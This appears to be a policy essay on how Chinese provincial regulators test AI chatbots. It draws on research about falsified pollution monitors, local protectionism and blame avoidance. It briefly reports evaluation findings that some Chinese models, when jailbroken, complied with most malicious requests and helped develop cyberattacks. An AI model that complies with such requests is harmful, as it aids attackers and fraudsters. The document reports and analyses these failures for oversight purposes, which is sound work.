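More encouragingly, He and colleagues found that factories just upstream of a monitor also released less ammonia nitrogen per unit of output, although the national target focused on COD. This result is uncertain because nearly half the firms did not report ammonia nitrogen, but it makes sense, since a treatment plant installed to reduce one pollutant can remove others too.

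Whether strict political testing makes AI models safer in other ways probably depends on how developers respond. Blocking a list of political keywords won't stop a model from helping with fraud, but training the model to recognise and refuse harmful requests in general might help with both political content and fraud.

### When officials change the reading

Selective enforcement makes some of the water cleaner. Officials can also falsify the readings, which improves their record but not the water. The two look the same to the central government because the reported numbers improve in both cases.

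*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to detect falsification in air pollution data. Cities automated their monitoring stations on different dates as part of the national "war on pollution". The researchers ran a separate regression discontinuity for each of 654 stations, comparing reported pollution just before and just after the station's automation date. Reported levels of PM10 (small particles in the air) rose by 35% immediately after automation and stayed higher.

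Real pollution is very unlikely to jump on the day a city changes its equipment, so the earlier readings were probably too low, most likely because of tampering. The American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) describes the manipulation as widespread, since reported pollution rose in more than 70% of the 123 cities. But the increase was statistically significant in only 33 of them, so the data often cannot show whether a particular city cheated.

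Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced these results, and the main finding held when they tried other weather data and statistical controls. In one part of the sample, they found a small jump in satellite-measured pollution, which would mean that the air really had become slightly dirtier. The jump was too small to matter and did not appear in the full sample.

After automation, online searches for face masks rose by 200% and for air filters by 28%, according to the original study. The false readings had apparently also misled the public, who bought too little protection because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

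Automation makes readings harder to falsify, but it does not stop officials from being selective about which factories they pressure. He and colleagues found a larger gap between upstream and downstream factories at automatic river stations than at manual ones. When officials could not easily alter the readings, they apparently put more pressure on the factories that affected them. This led to more real improvement upstream of the monitors, but also to a bigger difference between the places Beijing measured and those it did not.

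Automation did not end the tampering either. Some local officials sprayed water near air monitors to lower the readings. In 2016, the environment ministry took the stations away from city governments and hired six private companies to run them. The ministry paid the companies itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces, so that they would be less likely to grow close to any local government.

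Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, show how cities got around this. After the reform, the probability that a city gave another contract to the company running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. Once they signed such a contract, the stations' pollution readings fell, but satellite readings did not change. Cities also took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against firms within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with firms 30 to 45 kilometres away. As with the river monitors, the effect came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

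Cities chose when to sign these contracts, so the comparison is less reliable than one based on a fixed cut-off. Fisman and colleagues think this probably makes their estimates too small. By their rough calculation, the contracts undid between 65% and 130% of the reform's benefits in the cities that used them.

This matters for AI because some lawyers told Bit Wise that outside agencies carry out the tests. Even if the central CAC chose and paid all the agencies, a province could still offer them other work. A ban on this would be easy to write, but Fisman and colleagues suggest that a similar ban might have discouraged companies from bidding to run the air monitors.

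An AI test is easier to falsify than a river reading in one respect, because a province could report a score for questions it never asked. The central CAC could catch this by using software to ask each model a fresh sample of questions and comparing the result with the province's score. But if the sample were mostly political, provinces would have even more reason to focus their testing on politics.

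### What Beijing notices in a chatbot

A political slip by a chatbot is easy to notice, because any user can post a screenshot and any official will understand why it is a problem. But a user who gets a chatbot's help writing malware has no reason to tell anybody, and an official may need an expert to judge how dangerous the answer was. The theory therefore predicts that provinces will test strictly for politically sensitive output and weakly for most other dangers.

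*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) provides some recent evidence about what regulators notice. Graylin attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and spoke to people close to China's regulators, who described "safety" in practice as security and control of information. They paid comparatively little attention to misuse involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers mostly treated safety as a regulatory requirement rather than a research priority of their own.

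Graylin also reports that superiors consistently assess regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Stability already carries a one-vote veto, but a chatbot that explains how to break into a company's network would probably affect none of these unless it caused a major incident. These are impressions from conversations with unnamed people at one conference, but they are the most direct description so far of what a provincial leader would want from an AI test.

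Triolo, who was at the same conference, thinks the priorities are starting to change. Xi Jinping spoke there about keeping AI safe, and several Chinese institutions now study loss of control and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. Triolo points especially to Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has built extensive systems for evaluating models and agents. The two accounts are compatible, because researchers can study new risks years before officials test for them.

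The national standard covers more than politics. Its minimum question bank contains 400 questions on violations of socialist core values, 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that several risks in the 2024 version, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, are widely recognised in other countries.

The standard neglects weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control, which have no separate entry in its list. A draft standard on training data, which CSET has also translated, has a similar emphasis. It lists the main risks as violations of core values, discrimination, commercial violations and violations of other people's rights.

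### How Chinese models handle other dangers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, has published tests of several leading Chinese models. In 2025 it reported on models from the Hangzhou developer DeepSeek. The most secure of these complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. American reference models complied with 8%. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading official Chinese narratives as the American models did.

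Selective strictness would produce this pattern, in which a model keeps close to the Party's position on politics but has weak defences elsewhere. The pattern could also have other causes. A model trained on Chinese news will pick up official narratives without any pressure from a tester, and developers have their own reasons to avoid political trouble.

Newer models have improved unevenly. CAISI found that the safeguards on Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. But the model appeared to resist jailbreaks better than the other open-weight Chinese models CAISI had tested. No change to the national standard required this, so developers evidently do some safety work that the filing test does not require.

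The risks that the standard leaves out are growing. According to CAISI, Kimi K3, another Chinese model from 2026, outperformed GLM-5.2 on a test of how far a model can get in developing a working attack on software. The test does not measure whether the model would refuse a criminal's request, but a missing safeguard matters more in a model that is good at hacking.

CAISI's results are an imperfect guide to what the provincial CACs approved. The agency chose the tests, and it compares Chinese models with American ones during an intense rivalry between the two countries. It also evaluated models that people can download and run themselves, while a filing covers a service that the developer offers to the public in China, which may have an extra filter. However, the standard's 90% pass mark applies to the model's own answers before filtering, so it is reasonable to test the model without a filter.

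Chinese evaluators have found problems as well. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that in July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The institute rated one "controllable", three low risk and nine medium risk. Most of its published results are anonymous, so a provincial CAC that reads them may not learn which local developer has a problem. There is no public sign that a poor rating affects a filing.

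### Whether the gap comes from the testers or the standard

A provincial tester could follow the national standard fully without ever asking a model about biological weapons. The weak safeguards that CAISI found on biology and cyberattacks therefore do not show that local testers were careless. To test whether they are selective, researchers would need to look at risks that the standard covers but Beijing seldom notices, such as leaks of private data.

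| Subject of the question | In the standard's list | How likely Beijing is to notice a failure | Test if local testers are selective | Test if only the standard is narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inciting subversion | Yes | Very likely | Strict | Strict |
| Privacy, discrimination | Yes | Less likely | Weak | Strict |
| Cyberattacks, biological weapons | No separate entry | Unlikely before a major incident | Weak | Weak |

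The published evaluations mostly concern the top and bottom rows, where both explanations predict the same result. The middle row would distinguish between them, and researchers could test it fairly cheaply by putting the same questions on politics, privacy and discrimination to filed models from several provinces. If the models did well on politics and badly on the other two, and the gap varied between provinces after allowing for the quality of the developers, local testing would be a likely cause. A similar gap everywhere would suggest that the cause was Beijing or the industry as a whole.

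For now, the national standard explains the gap on weapons and cyberattacks better than a careless office in one province does. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou and Zhipu in Beijing, so different provincial offices handle their applications, yet CAISI found weak safeguards in models from both. Two companies are far too few to prove that the cause is national.

The standard lets testers decide whether to try jailbreaks. If provincial testers tried them on political questions but not on questions about fraud, they would be selectively strict, and a list of required questions would not reveal it.

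The same problem may have shaped the national standard, since officials in Beijing also have superiors and are more likely to get into trouble over a political scandal than over a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. It is also much easier to write a question about subversion, and to agree on what counts as a bad answer, than to write a good test for help with a biological weapon, and publishing such a test could be dangerous. Some of the omissions may therefore reflect the difficulty of measuring the risks as well as a lack of interest.

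Adding cyberattacks to the provincial test would probably work, because software can check whether an attack succeeds. Other risks are harder to measure. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is better to put tasks that are easy to measure in one job and tasks that are hard to measure in another, so that rewards for the first do not draw time away from the second. Provincial CACs could therefore keep the content tests, while specialists on fixed salaries check whether models help with weapons or show signs of deception.

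Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the Chinese institution best equipped for such work. But Triolo found little public evidence that the lab has any legal power to demand access to a company's model before launch, or that its findings influence approvals. The lab also builds its own models, so it would be testing its competitors' products.

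## Leniency towards local firms

A provincial CAC can also be strict with some companies and lenient with others. *Local protection* means treating local firms more leniently than firms from elsewhere. In an AI test, it would mean accepting answers from a local company's chatbot that the testers would mark as bad if the company came from another province.

Weak testing can look like leniency towards local firms when it has another cause. A province that wants growth may go easy on any company that brings jobs and taxes, including one with headquarters elsewhere. An office that lacks staff or skill tests all companies' models badly, whether or not it wants them to pass.

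### How to tell the causes apart

Suppose three companies ask the same province to test equally unsafe chatbots. One is a large local company, one is a Shanghai company that employs thousands of people in the province, and one is a Shanghai company with only a small branch there.

| Cause of weak testing | Large local company | Outside company, many local jobs | Outside company, small branch |
|---|---|---|---|
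| Local protection | Lenient test | Strict test | Strict test |
| Wish for growth | Lenient test | Lenient test | Strict test |
| Lack of staff or skill | Weak test | Weak test | Weak test |

To make this comparison with real companies, researchers would need an independent measure of each model's safety, because local companies might build safer models. They would also need to know where each company came from, what it contributed to the local economy, and how many trained testers the office had. If hiring more testers made the tests stricter for every company, the earlier leniency was probably due to a lack of staff.

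Several causes can also act together. An overworked office, for example, has to choose which companies to examine closely, and local ties may influence that choice.

### How provinces policed drug advertisements

The most direct evidence of biased enforcement comes from drug advertising. *From One to Many Central Plans* (Eberhardt, Wang and Yu, 2015) studies how provincial drug regulators treated local and outside firms between 2001 and 2005. Provincial governments set the regulators' budgets and appointed their top officials, so the regulators depended on the province much as provincial CACs do now.

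The regulators could choose whom to punish because most drug advertisements broke the rules. National standards banned any suggestion that a drug had a positive effect. In 2004 the national drug regulator reported that 62% of television advertisements and 95% of newspaper advertisements would be illegal if the rules were strictly enforced.

Provincial regulators reported offenders to the national regulator, which published the names of firms that had advertised illegally at least five times. Eberhardt and colleagues compared these names with lists of firms that held advertising licences in Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Inner Mongolia, the only provinces with such data. Their data covered 569 firms in 2,906 observations, each for one firm in one province in one year. Regulators named outside firms in about 11% of observations and local firms in about 1%. The gap of ten percentage points shrank to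 about eight after the researchers adjusted for each firm's size and earlier offences in the province.

Among outside firms, regulators were more likely to name those from distant provinces, and less likely to name those from provinces that traded heavily with the regulators' own or had a large drug industry. The estimated gap between outsiders and locals was about four points smaller when the outsider's home province had twice the drug output. Regulators were easier on firms from strong provinces even though those firms were the bigger threat to local producers. Eberhardt and colleagues suggest that regulators feared a strong province would retaliate against local firms.

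Tax revenue is a likely motive. Firms paid value-added tax in the province where they were based, and local governments kept a quarter of it. Across all 31 provinces, regulators singled out firms from other provinces more often where the drug industry made up a larger share of manufacturing. This result is less reliable because the researchers lacked licence data for most provinces and had to assume that every firm advertised everywhere.

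Local firms may also have understood better how their own regulator interpreted the rules, or outsiders may have advertised more aggressively to break into a new market. Eberhardt and colleagues looked for signs that outsiders exaggerated their drugs' benefits more and found none. A better check would compare how the same firm was treated at home and elsewhere, but only 16 of the 569 firms advertised in both places. Local protection is still the most plausible explanation for such a large gap.

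The main result was the same in the working paper, Eberhardt, Wang and Yu's *From One to Many Central Plans* (2014), but some details changed before publication. In the working paper, outside firms tied to a provincial government were six to eight points more likely to be on the list than other outsiders. In the final version, such ties made no significant difference on average, and they seemed to help firms whose home province had good relations with the regulator's province. The ranking of the three provinces also reversed. Zhejiang went from the most biased to the least, and Inner Mongolia from the least to the most. The working paper's own raw counts fit the final ranking better:

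| Province | Outside firms named | Local firms named | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 104 of 672 (15.5%) | 1 of 95 (1.1%) | 14.4 |
| Jiangsu | 59 of 438 (13.5%) | 9 of 421 (2.1%) | 11.3 |
| Zhejiang | 80 of 1,068 (7.5%) | 0 of 212 (0%) | 7.5 |

The three provinces named local firms only ten times in five years, so a few decisions could change the ranking. Local protection helps explain which firms the regulators punished, but not why they punished so few. They named only 11% of outsiders, which was hardly strict if most advertisements broke the rules, although some licensed firms may not have advertised at all.

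The bias occurred even though in 2000 the national drug regulator had forbidden provincial and lower-level offices to discriminate against outside drug sellers and had threatened officials with severe punishment.

### Weak food inspection without favouritism

Food safety provides more evidence on why enforcement can be weak for everyone. In *The Regional Determinants of Food Safety in China*, Holtkamp, Liu and McGuire used 2,107 news articles about food safety incidents between January 2004 and May 2011, collected by a graduate student and volunteers. They found that provinces whose governments spent 1% more per person had about 0.67% fewer reported incidents per person, after controlling for income, urbanisation and access to media. This fits the idea that better-funded regulators do a better job, but the researchers could not isolate spending on food inspection, so they used total provincial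 government spending.

In interviews, regulators also described a different motive, saying that some in areas that depended on farming deliberately enforced the rules less because they worried about growth. The statistics do not confirm this, since farming's share of the economy had no significant effect on reported incidents. However, news reports are a rough measure of food safety, and they matched only loosely with the 84 official counts the researchers found for comparison.

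Poor coordination can weaken inspections even when no official wants to protect anybody. Dong, Rashkova and Shi (2022), in *Food Safety Audits in Developing Economies*, used game theory to analyse a supplier and a buyer, each audited by a separate government agency. They call this arrangement "decentralised" because responsibility is split along the supply chain, though both agencies could belong to the same level of government.

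In the decentralised version, the agencies act one after the other and each minimises its own costs, so one agency may skip an audit because it expects the other to do one. A capable agency can even lead the supplier to take more risks, presumably because the supplier counts on the audit to catch a bad product before it leads to a bigger penalty.

In the centralised version, the agencies minimise their total costs and commit to their audits in advance. This gives at least one agency a stronger reason to audit, but that agency may be the cheaper and less capable one. The agencies also can't adjust to what the supplier and buyer do. As a result, centralised audits can make food less safe.

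These results come from a theoretical model, not from Chinese inspection records, so they show how such a system could fail but not how often it does. Chinese food regulation is still divided in a similar way. According to *Transforming Strategic Games into Biform Games* (2025), agriculture, health, police and other departments kept some responsibility for food safety even after a reorganisation in 2018.

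### Whether scale matters more than protection

Yasuda (2015) argues in *Why Food Safety Fails in China* that the main problem is scale, rather than corruption, obstructive local officials or weak state capacity. Scale here means the vast number of producers, the unwieldy bureaucracy and the size of the country. A national rule that suits one region or type of producer may be expensive or useless for another, so officials keep fighting over what the rules should be. The government tried coordinating bodies, campaigns, model production zones and a finer division of regulatory powers, but Yasuda thinks all four failed.

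Yasuda's *On Feeding the Masses* develops the argument using more than 200 interviews with food regulators and producers. Yasuda gave Levitt (2013) some examples for *China's top-down food safety system is failing*. Some people who tested food for pesticides did not understand why they were doing it, or assumed that someone higher up would check their work. Central campaigns used up local money that officials needed for routine monitoring. Local officials hesitated to invest in any approach because Beijing might soon change its policy. By Yasuda's count, it had reorganised food regulation five times in a decade. Yasuda thinks even the 2008 milk scandal happened partly because large dairy companies could not supervise so many small farmers.

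Scale and local protection lead to different predictions. If scale is the main problem, enforcement should be poor for local and outside firms alike, and regulators who know an area well should do better. If local protection is the main problem, regulators should treat outside firms more harshly than local ones, and moving power closer to the firms should make enforcement worse.

Lin and Liang (2025), in *Regulatory decentralization and food safety*, studied a reform that moved the supervision of food manufacturers from provincial governments to cities. The average number of food safety incidents fell by 51% in the cities that took over, which Lin and Liang attribute to better information and new local food safety rules. A single factory usually matters more to a city than to a province, so if cities strongly protected their firms, incidents should have increased. The result therefore supports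 Yasuda, unless the cities became better at hiding incidents. It may not apply to every kind of regulation, since *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources* argues that moving environmental enforcement up from counties to cities can reduce air pollution.

The drug study is better evidence that regulators protect local firms, because they named outside firms about ten times as often as local ones. Confusing rules and overworked inspectors could explain why many illegal advertisements went unpunished, but not this difference.

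The two explanations may fit different industries. Food inspectors deal with millions of small farms whose produce passes through traders and wholesale markets, so they often cannot trace a contaminated vegetable to anyone. Drug regulators could read the firm's name on the advertisement, which made it much easier to favour local firms.

AI testing is closer to drug advertising in this respect, because a provincial CAC knows which company submitted each application. Some of Yasuda's examples still apply, such as changing rules and testers who rely on a later check.

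Scale could also become a bigger problem for provincial CACs if registrations keep growing quickly. Tchuente (2026), in *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement*, found that American food enforcement got worse beyond a certain threshold, as if the industry had become "too big to monitor".

### The cost of protecting local car makers

Local protection can last for decades even when it makes the country poorer. *Local Protectionism, Market Structure, and Social Welfare* (Barwick, Cao and Li, 2021) examines it in China's car market, using records of every new car registered between 2009 and 2011. State-owned companies and joint ventures with foreign manufacturers sold far better in their home provinces than elsewhere. Xiali, for example, had 2.4% of the national market but 16.4% in its home city, Tianjin.

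Barwick and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of provincial borders to check whether local cars sell better only because buyers prefer them or live closer to the dealers. Incomes, tastes and transport costs are usually similar in such counties, but provincial policies change at the border. State-owned companies and joint ventures still sold much better on their home side. Private companies had little or no home advantage, which would be odd if buyers were only being loyal to local brands.

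Provinces protected their car makers with subsidies, cheaper tolls and rules about which cars taxi companies could buy. In 1999 Shanghai set the minimum price of a licence plate at 20,000 yuan for local cars and 98,000 yuan for others. Hubei, home to a rival manufacturer, retaliated by charging buyers of Shanghai's Santana an extra 70,000 yuan.

Barwick and colleagues estimated that protection in 2009 to 2011 worked like a discount of 31% on the cars of local state-owned companies and 18% on those of local joint ventures. The protection cost consumers 21.9 billion yuan, of which 12.6 billion came from people buying cars they would not otherwise have chosen and the rest from price increases by the protected companies. After counting company profits and tax revenue, the net loss to society was 8.4 billion yuan.

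The model behind these figures treats any unexplained home advantage as protection, so the figures could be too high. But they leave out longer-term damage, such as inefficient factories staying open, and the cost of raising taxes to pay for subsidies. Barwick and colleagues think including such costs could triple the net loss.

Most provinces would nevertheless lose by ending their protection alone. A province that did so would give up profits and tax revenue worth more to it than the benefit to its car buyers, and its companies would still face protection elsewhere. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each province does what is best for itself and the country ends up worse off. Barwick and colleagues conclude that only effective central oversight can end it. A ban on favouring local firms had existed since 1993, but the central government had not enforced it well.

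A province has even less reason to be strict with an unsafe chatbot, because the harm is spread across the country, whereas local car buyers bore some of the cost of protecting local car makers. Suppose approving an unsafe chatbot brings its home province 5 million yuan in taxes and causes 20 million yuan of harm nationwide. If 5% of the users live in the province, it suffers 1 million yuan of the harm and gains 4 million overall, while the country loses 15 million.

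The car study also gives a reason to expect less protection in AI. Private car makers received little or no protection, and many AI developers are private. Local officials told Barwick and colleagues that local leaders got less credit from their superiors for the growth of private firms. But some AI developers have local governments as shareholders, and the drug study found no significant link between a firm's ownership and how regulators treated outsiders. Private ownership may therefore reduce local protection in AI without removing it.

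### Looking for local protection in AI tests

A provincial CAC mainly tests companies based in its own province, so researchers cannot repeat the drug study's comparison within one province. If an office passes 90% of applications, nearly all from local companies, that rate does not show whether the office favours local companies or would pass almost anyone.

The province also has less to gain from local protection than drug regulators did. It cannot keep a rival's chatbot out of the local market by failing it, because the rival applies in its own province and a filing covers the whole country. A province can still give its own companies an easier test. This is the part of local protection that matters for safety, because it passes models that should fail, while harshness towards outsiders would only refuse models that should pass.

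AI testers probably have less room for favouritism than drug regulators had, because the national standard sets a numerical pass mark. The drug advertising rules were so broad that regulators could punish almost anyone. The central review may also correct some biased decisions.

The best way to detect local protection would be for provinces to test each other's models. Suppose Guangdong and Zhejiang both test the same group of models, half from each province, and find these numbers of bad answers per 1,000 questions:

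| Models | Guangdong testers | Zhejiang testers |
|---|---|---|
| From Guangdong | 60 | 100 |
| From Zhejiang | 90 | 70 |

Guangdong's testers find 40 fewer bad answers in the Guangdong models than Zhejiang's testers do, and Zhejiang's testers find 20 fewer in the Zhejiang models than Guangdong's do. The average home advantage is therefore 30. We take the average because one province's testers may be stricter with all models. In this example, Zhejiang's testers find ten more bad answers than Guangdong's in any model, apart from the home advantage. An office that merely lacked skill would find too few bad answers in all the models, without favoring local ones.

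Provinces might behave differently if they knew about the experiment. The drug study suggests that they would be lenient towards models from powerful provinces for fear of retaliation, and two provinces could agree to be lenient towards each other's models. The central CAC could reduce this risk by choosing the provinces at random and not telling them who else was testing the same models.

Local regulators could still favor local companies because they want economic growth, since these companies usually bring more jobs and taxes than distant ones. Companies that apply through a subsidiary in another province would help separate the two motives. Mercedes-Benz's voice assistant, for example, went through Beijing's CAC. If Beijing treated outside companies with many local employees the same as similar local companies, growth would be the better explanation. There may be too few such companies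 for a convincing comparison.

A simpler experiment would focus on how testers judge borderline answers. The central CAC could give testers the same borderline answers, telling some that the model came from a local company and others that it came from elsewhere. If the testers accepted more answers with the local label, they would be favouring local companies. This would not detect testers who help local companies by choosing easier questions, so the central CAC would also need to compare the questions testers choose for local and outside models.

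Researchers outside the government could not run either experiment, but they might be able to use registrations for a rougher comparison. They could test many pairs of similar registered applications from Hangzhou companies, with one in each pair using a model from Hangzhou and the other a model from Beijing. If the applications using local models had more safety problems, Zhejiang's CAC might be favouring the local developers. The researchers would first have to test each model on its own to rule out that the local models were less safe.

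## How fear of blame changes testing

A tester who would like a local company's chatbot to pass also has to consider that it might later cause a scandal. The tester can be cautious, which makes a scandal less likely, or practise *blame avoidance*, which makes the tester less likely to be held responsible if one happens.

A tester who suspects that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice is being cautious if they ask it another 200 medical questions. If they ask the company to sign a statement that the advice is safe, they are avoiding blame, because the signature gives them something to show superiors but doesn't change the advice. Some actions do both, since the statement may also reduce the danger if the company checks its model properly before signing.

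The idea comes from research on democracies. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Politicians therefore look for scapegoats or pass difficult decisions to someone else. Hood, in *The Blame Game*, finds the same habits throughout government, where officials protect themselves through spin, the way they divide responsibilities, and standard routines. Hood doesn't think this is all bad, since arguments about blame can help establish who is responsible for what.

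Like elected politicians, Chinese officials try to avoid blame, though they worry more about their superiors than about voters. *Blame Avoidance in China's Cadre Responsibility System* (Li, Ni and Wang, 2021) draws on three field studies in Guangdong. It found that low-ranking officials challenged the standards their superiors judged them by, attributed failures to other causes, and shifted the risk of blame to others, sometimes before anyone had been blamed. Fear of blame could therefore affect both how a province tests an AI model and what it tells Beijing if the model later goes wrong.

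### Why a false pass brings more blame

If a province approves an unsafe chatbot, users may post its worst answers online, and superiors will want to know who approved it. The public never finds out what it missed when the province holds back a safe chatbot. The developer knows what the public missed, but it can't easily prove that its model was safe, and it may not want to quarrel with the office that will test its next one.

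Superiors can make this imbalance worse. The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants* reports on research by Don Moynihan and Poul Nielsen, which found that performance data made elected politicians more willing to hold officials responsible, but only when the results were bad. If Chinese leaders react similarly, a provincial office could be blamed for one mistake even if it tested 200 other models well.

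The imbalance is probably smaller for famous companies. If Shanghai's CAC held back the city's best-known model for a year, the mayor would hear about it. Fear of blame may therefore make provinces strictest with small developers, whose complaints carry little weight. To outsiders, this could easily look like favouritism towards large local firms.

### How sharing the blame moves the pass mark

A simple example with invented numbers shows how lopsided blame affects the pass mark. Suppose that models with higher test scores are less likely to turn out to be unsafe:

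| Test score | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Below 90% | 60% |
| 90–92% | 30% |
| 92–94% | 15% |
| 94–96% | 8% |
| 96–98% | 4% |
| Above 98% | 1% |

A false pass does the public four times as much harm as a false refusal, so we can count them as 4 points and 1 point. Passing a model is then worthwhile if the chance that it is unsafe is below 20%. The best pass mark for the public is therefore 92%.

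The provincial office counts blame instead of harm. It expects 1 point of blame for refusing a safe model and 19 for passing an unsafe one. A model that scores 95% has an 8% chance of being unsafe, so the expected blame for passing it is 8% of 19, or about 1.5 points. The expected blame for holding it back is 92% of 1, or about 0.9 points, so the office holds it back. The office only passes models with less than a 5% chance of being unsafe, which means a pass mark of 96%.

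Now suppose the central CAC takes some of the blame for a false pass, since it made the final decision:

| Share of blame the centre takes | Cost of a false pass to the province | Highest risk the province accepts | Province's pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 points | 5% | 96% |
| Half | 9.5 points | 10% | 94% |
| 80% | 3.8 points | 21% | 92% |
| 95% | 0.95 points | 51% | 90% |

When the centre takes 80% of the blame, the province chooses the mark that is best for the public, but if the centre takes almost all of it, the province becomes too lenient.

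A good central review can lower the province's mark even if Beijing takes no blame. If Beijing catches 80% of the unsafe models that the province passes, only one in five reaches the public. The province's expected loss falls from 19 points to 3.8, and the mark again falls to 92%. If Beijing also takes half of the remaining blame, the mark falls to 90%. This assumes that the province suffers no embarrassment when Beijing rejects a model it has passed, which is probably unrealistic.

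The desire for growth has the same effect. If local leaders want AI companies so much that the office loses 5 points for a false refusal instead of 1, the mark falls from 96% to 92% even without Beijing's involvement. Fear of blame can therefore correct some of the leniency that growth targets and local ties produce, but the two won't necessarily balance.

A higher pass mark also holds back many safe models. If the province in the example raises its mark from 92% to 96%, between 85% and 92% of the extra models it stops are safe.

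### What a worried tester can do

The best response to fear of blame is to test more thoroughly. A tester can write new questions, try to get around the model's refusals and check its answers with a doctor. This catches more unsafe models without holding back more safe ones, but it takes time and skill, so an office that lacks either will look for an easier response.

Delaying is easier than deciding, because an office that keeps asking for more documents never has to approve a doubtful model or explain a refusal. Delay protects the public from an unsafe model as long as the model stays offline, but it also keeps safe models from the public, and the office doesn't learn which models are safe.

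Testers can also protect themselves from blame with paperwork, by filling a file with forms and signatures that prove everyone followed the procedure. The national standard helps, because a tester who has asked all the required questions can blame any later failure on the standard. Such a tester has little reason to ask extra questions, because they would have to deal with any problem they found and would get no credit if they found none.

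In interviews for *Frightened Mandarins* (Wang 2022), Chinese officials said that reforms meant to make them more accountable had produced checklists and forms for work safety, food safety and environmental protection. Many officials coped by not worrying too much about whether the forms were accurate. An AI test file could likewise look complete but contain little information.

The provincial tester can also pass the decision up to the central CAC. This is sensible if the province has found something it can't judge and explains the problem, because the central reviewers then know where to look. But a written warning is also evidence that the province had doubts when it forwarded the model. If the model later causes a scandal, that record could make the province look worse than if it had noticed nothing. A province that mainly fears blame may therefore forward the model with a clean report,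 leaving the central CAC to decide without the information it needs.

### What officials did when inspectors came

Wang's study provides good evidence that fear can make Chinese officials do less. It examines the anti-corruption campaign that began in late 2012, in which provinces sent inspection teams to the cities and counties below them. Between 2013 and 2017, the teams made 2,905 visits, half of which lasted 39 days or less. Inspectors looked for bribes and any other broken rules, and provincial leaders linked the inspectors' promotions to the number of cases they uncovered.

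Wang measured how much work officials did using records of 545,753 plots of land that local land bureaus had proposed for auction. The area proposed fell by about 15% in the month after an inspection. In a stricter comparison, between counties with the same history of earlier inspections, it fell by 25% to 40% in most months. The decline lasted months longer than the typical visit, so the time inspectors took up doesn't fully explain it.

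Honest officials also had reason to be afraid. Chinese officials often get things done by skipping a procedure or borrowing money from another project, and an inspector could punish them for either. Wang quotes a saying popular among officials: "Do less work, make fewer mistakes; do no work, make no mistakes."

The drop could also mean that corrupt officials had stopped proposing corrupt deals. Wang checked this using data on arrests and unusually high or low land prices, and found that reduced corruption explained almost none of the decline. Wang cautions that this finding depends on strong assumptions. The effect on total activity is more reliable, because officials had only a few days' notice of an inspection and the timing depended largely on factors like when team leaders were available.

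The effect of fear on AI testing depends on whether a model is online while officials do nothing. A new chatbot stays offline until someone approves its filing, so testers who fear blame would hold back more models. An AI companion that is already running stays online while the provincial CAC decides whether to question its annual safety report, so the same fear could make supervision more lenient. Wang reports that inspections also had negative effects on environmental regulation, where officials who do less probably leave more polluters alone.

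The number of filings is still growing quickly, and filings in Beijing now take less time, which would be surprising if testers were very afraid of blame. However, these figures leave out models that are still waiting.

Party leaders have tried to counter this kind of inaction. In 2015 Li Keqiang, then the premier, called it another form of corruption, and in 2019 Xi Jinping warned officials not to use the anti-corruption campaign as an excuse for it. Excusing honest mistakes would be a stronger remedy. In the example above, it would reduce the tester's penalty for a false pass and so lower a pass mark that was too high. The rule would work better if it excused testers who had tried to find problems and reported the ones they found, rather than any tester with complete paperwork, since the latter would lead testers to concentrate on the paperwork.

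### Who takes the blame when a policy fails

The example also depends on how much blame the centre accepts, and research on pollution suggests that it may not accept much. Ran (2017), in *Understanding Blame Politics in China's Decentralized System of Environmental Governance*, used official documents and extensive fieldwork to study why local control, which should bring decisions closer to the people affected, had worked so badly in China. Ran suggests that the system may result from a game in which central and local governments shift blame to each other.

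Ran develops the argument in a 2020 essay for *Issues in Science and Technology*, *The Mystery of China's Glorious Green Dreams*. National leaders announce ambitious policies and get the credit for them, while local environmental bureaus have to carry them out. These bureaus are weak, and other local agencies leave them the hardest tasks. When the bureaus fail, the media report on bad local officials, which makes the central government look determined to fix the problem. Most Chinese people already trust the centre more than their local government, so they find this story easy to believe.

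The bureaus respond by protecting themselves. One local environmental official told Ran that it was impossible to meet all the binding targets, so "we have to produce fake data". According to Ran, policymakers in Beijing know about the false data but have no effective way to check it.

Ran's evidence shows that blame often falls on local officials. It is weaker evidence that leaders designed the system to shift blame onto them, since leaders could have left pollution to local governments for other reasons, such as cost. Environmental policy has also changed. Ran (2024), in *From political incentive to blame avoidance*, writes that China has made great progress since 2012 and that many researchers now describe a more centralised system.

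The heads of central agencies are sometimes punished too. Zheng Xiaoyu, who ran the national drug regulator, was executed in 2007 after a court convicted him of bribery and dereliction of duty. *The Obstacles of Outsourcing Imported Food Safety to China* (Liu, 2010) reports that the agency approved 150,000 new drugs in his eight years there. At the busiest time, one official had to review more than 30 applications a day. To reduce the backlog, Zheng let provincial drug offices verify the application papers, and the national agency missed fake applications as a result. The death sentence was for bribery, so the case doesn't show what would have happened to an honest regulator who made the same mistakes.

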